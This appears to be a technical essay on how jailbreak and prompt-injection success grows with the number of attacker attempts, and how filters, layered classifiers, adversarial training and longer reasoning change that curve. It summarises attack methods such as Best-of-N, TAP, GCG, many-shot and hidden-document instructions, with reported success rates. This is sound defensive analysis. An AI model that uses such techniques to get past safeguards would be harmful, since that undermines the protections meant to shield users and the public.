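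### Two budgets in developers' own tests

Prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, and developers now publish some results for more than one number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for attacks on a version that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

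The drop from 78.6% to 57.1% is consistent with very different curves of success rate against number of attempts. If the safeguards multiplied every scenario's per-attempt success rate by the same factor, that factor would be about 1/11, based on a Beta fit to the undefended figures, and a single attempt would succeed about 1.6% of the time. If they instead made 27% of the scenarios impossible and left the rest unchanged, a single attempt would succeed about 13% of the time. The two cases would be easy to distinguish by measuring success at one attempt, but at 2,000 attempts they would differ by only about ten points, with the first case higher.

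Averages over many attempts are even less useful, because an average is compatible with any exponent. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and reported the share of individual attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the per-attempt rate for the later Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5% with safeguards on.

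Better data would be fairly easy to collect, because a separate classifier does not alter the protected model's answers. A tester could run one set of attacks on the unprotected model, continue past the first success on each request, and store every harmful exchange. Running the classifier over the stored exchanges would give r for each request at any threshold, and the products p × r would give the defended curve at every budget. The hardest requests would remain a problem, because a request with p of one in 10,000 yields about one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, which is too few to estimate its miss rate.

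The judge would also need careful checking, because its false alarms matter most when the defense is strong. By the formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of answers as successful jailbreaks has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success in 1,000 answers.

### Several layers

Most providers combine several safeguards. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what this is worth for computer security in general. Suppose an attack has to get past k layers, each of which misses a share m of attempts, and that the layers fail independently. One attempt then gets through with probability m^k, and the chance L that at least one of N attempts does is

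L = 1 − (1 − m^k)^N

For small L, the number of attempts needed is approximately

N ≈ L / m^k

Each added layer multiplies the attempts by 1/m, so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of layers.

In Lohn's example, the defender wants to keep L, the chance of any breach, at 0.001. Ten layers that each miss 43% of attempts meet that limit for only five attempts. With 20 layers the defender can allow about 21,000 attempts, and with 25 more than a million. An attacker needs about 3,200 attempts for an even chance of success against ten layers, and 15 million against 20.

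The attacker's effort can grow exponentially with the number of layers while the exponent b stays the same. If each layer misses the same share, 43%, on every request, ten layers multiply every success rate by 0.43^10, or about 0.0002. The attacker then needs about 4,600 times as many attempts at every budget, but the slope of the line does not change.

Lohn assumes equal layers because, for a given average miss rate, they are the worst case for the defender. Two layers that each miss 50% let 25% of attempts through. If one misses 20% and the other 80%, only 16% get through.

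In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the second stage examines only what the first stage flags. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one stage, so the two stages are not two layers in this sense. If the first stage misses 1% of attacks and the second misses 2% of those it receives, the system misses about 3%. Two classifiers with the same miss rates and independent errors would together miss 0.02% if either could block an attack on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage to flag almost all known attacks and accept many false alarms there. The cascade saves computation, and its robustness comes from the quality of each stage.

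### Whether layers fail independently

If two layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same attempts, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two independent layers that each miss 10% let 1% through. With a correlation of 0.5, they let 5.5% through, and the second layer has not even halved the attacker's success rate.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The safeguards included a classifier, two probes, a filter for unlikely text and an added instruction to refuse. They tested each one on 100 harmful requests, using an attack designed with knowledge of that safeguard.

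Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected Vicuna model provided a baseline for judging the correlations. They broke overlapping sets of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from this baseline. The safeguards evidently do not fail independently, and much of the overlap comes from some requests being easier to break than others. Among pairs that did not include the classifier, 71% of the association disappeared after controlling for how easily each request was broken without safeguards.

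Multiplying separately measured rates also gave wrong predictions for the whole stack. The predicted attack success was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

Layers can be correlated across attempts or across requests, and the two kinds of correlation affect the slope differently. If a prompt that gets past one layer tends to get past the next, r is higher on that request and the attacker needs fewer attempts, which only hurts the defender. If instead the same requests are hard to get past every layer, the combined protection is weak on easy requests and very strong on hard ones, which is the condition for a tilt. In the earlier example, one fully aligned layer lowered an exponent of 0.3 to 0.15. A second such layer would lower it to 0.10 and a third to 0.075.

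Alotaibi and Ahmed designed a separate prompt against each safeguard and checked which requests got through, so the correlations they compared with 0.62 were measured across requests. These correlations are a reason for caution when multiplying average miss rates, but they also suggest that stacking safeguards may change the slope somewhat. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test this by varying the attack budget.

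Layers that work in different ways may agree less about individual attempts. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier agreed less about past jailbreak attempts than two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. But those attacks were a fixed collection. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well blocked none of the prompts designed to evade it. The classifier in the same stack cut attack success from 74% to 3% under one attack, but let through 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search effort. A miss rate or correlation measured against one attacker may therefore not hold for another.

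An attacker who can learn which layer stopped each attempt can work on the layers one at a time. The total effort is then the sum of the effort needed for each layer, rather than the product. Defenders can hide which layer stopped an attempt.

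## What each kind of change does to defense budgets

The many-shot paper objects that intercept shifts only delay the attacker. These shifts multiply the number of attempts an attack needs by a fixed factor, and as computation gets cheaper, attackers can eventually afford enough attempts to offset it. A smaller exponent gives the defender a gain that grows with the attacker's budget, so it should last longer.

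### The case for changing the exponent

Suppose the attacker's failure rate after N attempts per request is F(N) = N^(−0.3), and the attacker wants to break 90% of the requests. Setting F to 0.1 gives N = 0.1^(−1/0.3), or about 2,150 attempts. A filter that lets through one harmful answer in ten on every request raises this to 21,500. A defense that instead halves the exponent to 0.15 raises it to 4.6 million.

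If the number of attempts the attacker can make doubles every year, the filter's gain lasts 3.3 years, because 2^3.3 is about ten. The gain from the halved exponent lasts 11 years. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

| Success rate the attacker wants | Attempts, no defense | With the filter | With the exponent halved | Years gained, filter | Years gained, halved exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
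| 50% | 10 | 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 2,150 | 21,500 | 4.6 million | 3.3 | 11 |
| 99% | 4.6 million | 46 million | 22 trillion | 3.3 | 22 |

If halving the exponent is the only change, an attack that needed N attempts needs N², so the defense gains most against attacks that already took the most attempts. To add as many attempts at 90% success, a filter would have to let through only one harmful answer in 2,150. If the number of attempts attackers could make grew tenfold a year, the filter would delay them by one year and the halved exponent by 3.3 years. Faster growth would shorten both delays by the same proportion.

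### Small budgets and capped attempts

The filter is the better defense below about 100 attempts. The power law is unreliable for very few attempts, so the rates here come from a Beta distribution with the same exponent and height. At one attempt, the attacker's success rate is 19% with no defense, 2% with the filter and 10% with the halved exponent. At ten attempts, the rates are 51%, 15% and 30%. At about 100 attempts, both defenses hold the success rate to 50%.

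A provider that can keep attackers below 100 attempts should therefore prefer the filter. *Fair ASR* notes that commercial services set quotas and that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or account suspension. In many-shot attacks, the context window limits the number of shots, although windows have grown.

Bans also let a filter cut an attacker's overall chance of success by almost the same factor as it cuts the success rate per attempt. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of losing the account. On a request with a success rate p of 0.001, the attacker gets an answer before being banned about 9% of the time. If the filter lowers p tenfold, to 0.0001, that chance falls to about 1%.

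For an attacker who can open new accounts, the ban raises the cost of each attempt but doesn't limit the number of attempts. If an account costs $5 and lasts 100 attempts, each attempt costs five cents more. This multiplies the cost of every attempt by a constant, so it is another intercept shift.

Lohn also models the harder case of attackers who learn and break the layers one at a time. The defense then depends mostly on detection. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, a 5% chance of detection per attempt and 100,000 attackers, the chance that anyone gets through undetected is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate, the number of layers or the attempts per layer cuts that chance to roughly one in a hundred million. The model assumes that attackers share nothing with each other and that the defender repairs every broken layer after a detection. The first assumption is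 doubtful for language models, because people who jailbreak them often publish their methods.

### Two ways to halve an exponent

The figure of 4.6 million attempts is far outside the evidence, because Biroli tested budgets only up to about 10,000 attempts and found no fixed exponent even in that range. Under the log-normal law fitted to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker needs about 700 attempts for 90% success. The filter still multiplies this by ten. How much a halved exponent helps depends on how the defense achieves it.

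A defense that squares every success rate doubles every barrier and halves the exponent at very large N. The attacker then needs about 450,000 attempts to reach the target, 640 times as many as with no defense. Another defense might also halve that exponent by widening the spread between requests while leaving the average barrier alone, but the attacker then needs only about 1,600 attempts, a little over twice as many as with no defense. A defender comparing products should ask for the effort multiplier at a stated success rate, since the exponent alone does not determine it.

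### Attacker effort and defense spending

Whether defense budgets can keep up depends on an exponent, written s here, that describes how the effort an attacker needs for a given success rate grows with the defender's spending D. It differs from b, the exponent that describes how attack success grows with the attacker's effort against a fixed defense. The claim that only a change of exponent lets budgets keep up conflates the two.

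Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, the computation an attacker must spend to breach a system. Encryption is the ideal case because each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it but adds almost no work for the defender. The table shows what a defender must spend to keep up with an attacker whose budget doubles every year, both under this relationship and under less favorable ones.

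| How the effort needed grows with spending D | Growth in spending needed to keep pace | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of spending multiplies it by 10 | One more unit every 3.3 years | 3 more units |
| As D² (s = 2) | 41% a year | 32 times as much |
| As D (s = 1) | Doubling every year | 1,000 times as much |
| As the square root of D (s = 0.5) | Quadrupling every year | A million times as much |

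In the first row, the defender can keep pace with the attacker indefinitely by shifting the intercept, without changing b. Filters that fail independently would put a defender in this row, if we ignore the harmless requests they block. With s below 1, the defender falls behind unless its budget grows faster than the attacker's.

The exponent b still affects how much attacker effort a given defense budget adds. As shown at the beginning, raising the height A by a factor c multiplies the attempts by c^(1/b). If A grows in proportion to D^r, effort grows as D^(r/b), so s equals r/b. With r = 0.2, an exponent b of 0.3 gives s = 0.67, and effort grows more slowly than spending. Halving b to 0.15 gives s = 1.33, and effort grows faster than spending. The best remaining argument for lowering b is that it increases the effect of every later intercept shift on attacker effort. This argument holds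 only when spending raises A as a power of D. In the first row of the table, effort would have kept up with spending without a lower b.

### Adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) measured something close to s. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models into classifiers, for example to detect spam, and attacked them with short token strings optimized with GCG. They defended the models with adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. They plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for training, both on logarithmic scales.

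The slope was below 1 for every model size plotted, so doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation an attack needed. An attacker who increased computation at the same rate as the defender would therefore gain an advantage. The defender did even worse against new attacks or unfamiliar placements of the string. For example, models trained against strings at the end of the prompt did not reliably resist strings at the beginning, whatever their size.

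Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favor, because spending the same share of their original training computation on adversarial training forced the attacker to spend a larger share. Howe and colleagues conclude that defense could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues with model size. They extrapolate from spam filters of up to 12 billion parameters, and language models that write open-ended answers may behave differently. They also name circuit breakers, separate safeguard models and adversarial training methods that use less computation as untested ways to change the slope.

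The slope s also doesn't account for how often each side must spend computation. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of that computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The adversarial training used about as much computation as ten attacks, but it protects every input, whereas the attacker must spend computation on each one. This may make it worthwhile for a provider facing thousands of attacked inputs, even with s below 1, but it is less worthwhile against someone who needs to succeed only once.

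Howe and colleagues also estimated the other exponent from the same experiments. They modeled the odds of success, ASR / (1 − ASR), as proportional to the attacker's computation to the power a. When success is nearly certain, the failure rate falls as computation to the power −a, so a takes the place of b. Even without adversarial training, larger models often had a slightly smaller a, though not on every task. Howe and colleagues' 2% target is at the opposite end of the curve from the worked example's 90%, so a defense could look poor on their chart and still considerably increase the computation needed to break most requests.

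### Longer reasoning

A provider can also use more computation per query by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models from OpenAI. In the main tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The researchers varied the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning, and reported attack success rates as heat maps without fitting an exponent.

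For a many-shot attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer, sometimes after an initial rise. This did not hold for harmful requests, where an automated attacker with up to 25 tries usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacker could remove the harmful intent from a request until an answer no longer clearly broke the policy, and longer reasoning does not resolve that ambiguity.

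They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them the level. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest, about twice as many as at the lowest.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models that were forced to think for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. On one of them, QwQ-32B, the success rate of instructions hidden in a document fell from about 65% to about 25%. If the attempts needed are inversely proportional to the success rate, 160 times the reasoning raised the attacker's effort by a factor of 2.6, which makes s roughly 0.2. This estimate rests on two approximate readings from a test that did not let the attacker retry, so it is useful only for showing that s is well below 1. For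 openly harmful requests, extra reasoning made almost no difference, so s was close to zero.

If the attacker can read the reasoning, longer reasoning makes an attack more likely to succeed. Each token is another opportunity for the model to write something the attacker wants, so the probability that it does so at least once grows like 1 − (1 − p)^L, where p is the probability per token and the reasoning length L replaces the number of attempts. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer.

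Later work suggests that reasoning adds most to models that already resist attack. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that images altered to fool another company's model still fooled OpenAI's reasoning model 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown, down only from 46%. They then compared three image-reading models with low, medium and high amounts of adversarial training, and added a written instruction to disregard the attack. After 300 steps of optimization, the instruction had made the attack much harder on the most heavily trained model but hardly any harder on the medium one. The attack succeeded completely on the least trained model. A defender who budgets only for reasoning may therefore gain little, and adversarial training beforehand may increase the gain.

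Reasoning also creates new targets. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. They also found that attacks succeeded more often in cases where a model had reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck. The provider also pays for the extra reasoning on harmless queries, unless it can tell in advance which queries need it.

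### An attacker with one request

The population curve describes someone who attacks a whole benchmark. A person who wants one particular answer has a single success rate p per attempt and needs 1/p attempts on average. For this person, b matters only because it reflects how likely the request is to be a hard one.

The table applies the worked example, with the Beta distribution, to individual requests.

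| | No defense | Filter | Exponent halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts for the median request | 14 | 140 | 160 |
| Requests that take fewer than 10 attempts on average | 45% | None | 25% |
| Requests that take more than 1,000 | 14% | 28% | 38% |
| Requests that take more than a million | 1.8% | 3.5% | 13% |

A lower exponent means more requests with tiny p, but it also leaves a quarter of the requests nearly open, whereas the filter makes each one take at least ten times as much effort. The halved exponent is the better choice if the requests that could cause mass harm are among the 13%, but a poor one if they are among the 25%. The benchmark average does not show which group they are in.

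The exponent b also affects when a sensible attacker gives up. After N failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is b / (b + β + N) under the Beta distribution, or roughly b/N. An attacker who values an answer at the cost of 10,000 attempts should therefore stop after about 3,000 failures if b is 0.3, and after about 1,500 if b is 0.15. The filter leaves the stopping point near 3,000 because it does not change b. By the time they stop, these attackers have broken 91% of the requests without a defense, 82% with the filter and 67% with the halved exponent. This calculation assumes the attacker knows the shape of the curve and weighs costs, which a determined attacker might not do.

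### Jailbreaks that work more than once

Best-of-N has to search separately for each request, but some jailbreaks work on many requests and have to be found only once. If a reusable method takes a million attempts to find and then gets answers to 10,000 requests, it averages 100 attempts per answer. In the worked example, a Best-of-N attacker who stops at the first success on each request needs about 340 attempts per answer to break 90% of the requests, even without a defense. The reusable method's average falls with each further use and does not depend on b or A for repeated attempts.

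Elaborate jailbreaks can reduce this advantage by making the model's answers worse, but the loss was smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The best method they know of for evading classifiers caused almost no loss. They advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, and it is probably even smaller for newer models.

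The effort needed to find a reusable jailbreak therefore belongs in a separate budget. A defender can increase that effort, which the bounty programs for classifiers tried to measure, and can shorten the time for which the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that takes a million attempts to find and stops working after a day is worth far less to an attacker than one that lasts a year. Monitoring and quick retraining so belong in the defense budget, although they don't change how attack success grows with attempts.

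### Attackers who change method

A multiplier measured on one attack applies only while that attack takes the least effort. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Fair ASR* found that TAP, in which another model proposes and prunes prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls to the target, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. An attacker able to make more calls would switch from TAP to Best-of-N.

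The same comparison included ReNeLLM, which uses another model to rewrite each request. It broke 99% of requests on this model with an average of 2.5 calls to it, plus many calls to the rewriting model. Halving the exponent for Best-of-N would have no practical value on this model because the attacker would use ReNeLLM instead.

The best attack can also use fewer attempts as the token budget grows. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack that surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless text. The attacker had a fixed number of tokens to divide between longer prompts and more attempts. With 10,000 tokens, the best attack added about 1,000 tokens of text to each prompt and made nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, it added about 10,000 and made five. Limiting the number of attempts would have done little to stop this attacker, so a provider would need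 to limit tokens as well.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation, in trillions of operations, needed for attacks to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests, both for the open model Qwen3-4B and for a version with extra safety training. The comparison shows how switching affects the value of a defense.

| Attack | Ordinary model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
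| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | Never reached half | 189.0 |

The training multiplied the effort needed to break the model with PAIR by 1.4. It made the model easier to break with GCG, perhaps because the training used only natural-language attacks. An attacker free to choose would use templates, which took the least effort both before and after the training, and would need about 16% more effort than before.

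A developer's own training can also weaken a model's defenses. In the Tulu 3 family, jailbreak templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to break half of the requests after supervised fine-tuning, but only 25.7 trillion after two further stages of training. A provider that keeps improving a model must therefore use part of its safety budget to restore lost robustness before it can make attacks harder than they were.

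### One number for a safeguard

Some evaluators now summarize a defense with a single ratio. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then divides the result with the defense by the result without it. This ratio equals the effort multiplier when every request gets a single attempt, but with larger budgets it depends on the stopping point. The table shows the ratio for the worked example when the attacker stops at the first success or at the cap.

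| Cap on attempts per request | Filter | Exponent halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

The filter makes every request take ten times as many attempts to break, but its ratio falls toward 2 as the cap rises. With a large cap, about 70% of the attempts on the undefended model go to requests that stay unbroken, and the filter only doubles the number of those requests. A buyer who saw only the ratio of 2.1 would undervalue the filter by a factor of five, and one who saw 10 might expect the filter to keep a fivefold advantage over the halved exponent at every budget.

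### What to ask of a proposed safeguard

The calculations above suggest some questions for a defender deciding what to buy:

1. How many attempts, and how many tokens, can one attacker use before a limit or a ban takes effect? If the answer is a few dozen attempts, the multiplier at small budgets matters most, and a change of exponent is a poor reason to pay more.
2. How much more does the cheapest attack cost at 50% success and at 90%? The tester should choose the cheapest attack again after adding the safeguard, since it may no longer be the same one.
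3. What would the next tenfold increase in attacker effort cost, in money and in harmless requests refused? A safeguard that is cheap to repeat can keep pace with attackers through intercept shifts alone.
4. Does the defender pay once, at every new version of the model, or on every query? Adversarial training, classifiers and long reasoning differ greatly here.
5. Which requests become hard? For the few that could do the most damage, a measured success rate for each one is more useful than any average.
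6. How long would a reusable jailbreak go unnoticed, and how long would it take to close? A strong result on repeated attempts does not answer this, and the attacker who finds such a method has no further use for repeated attempts.
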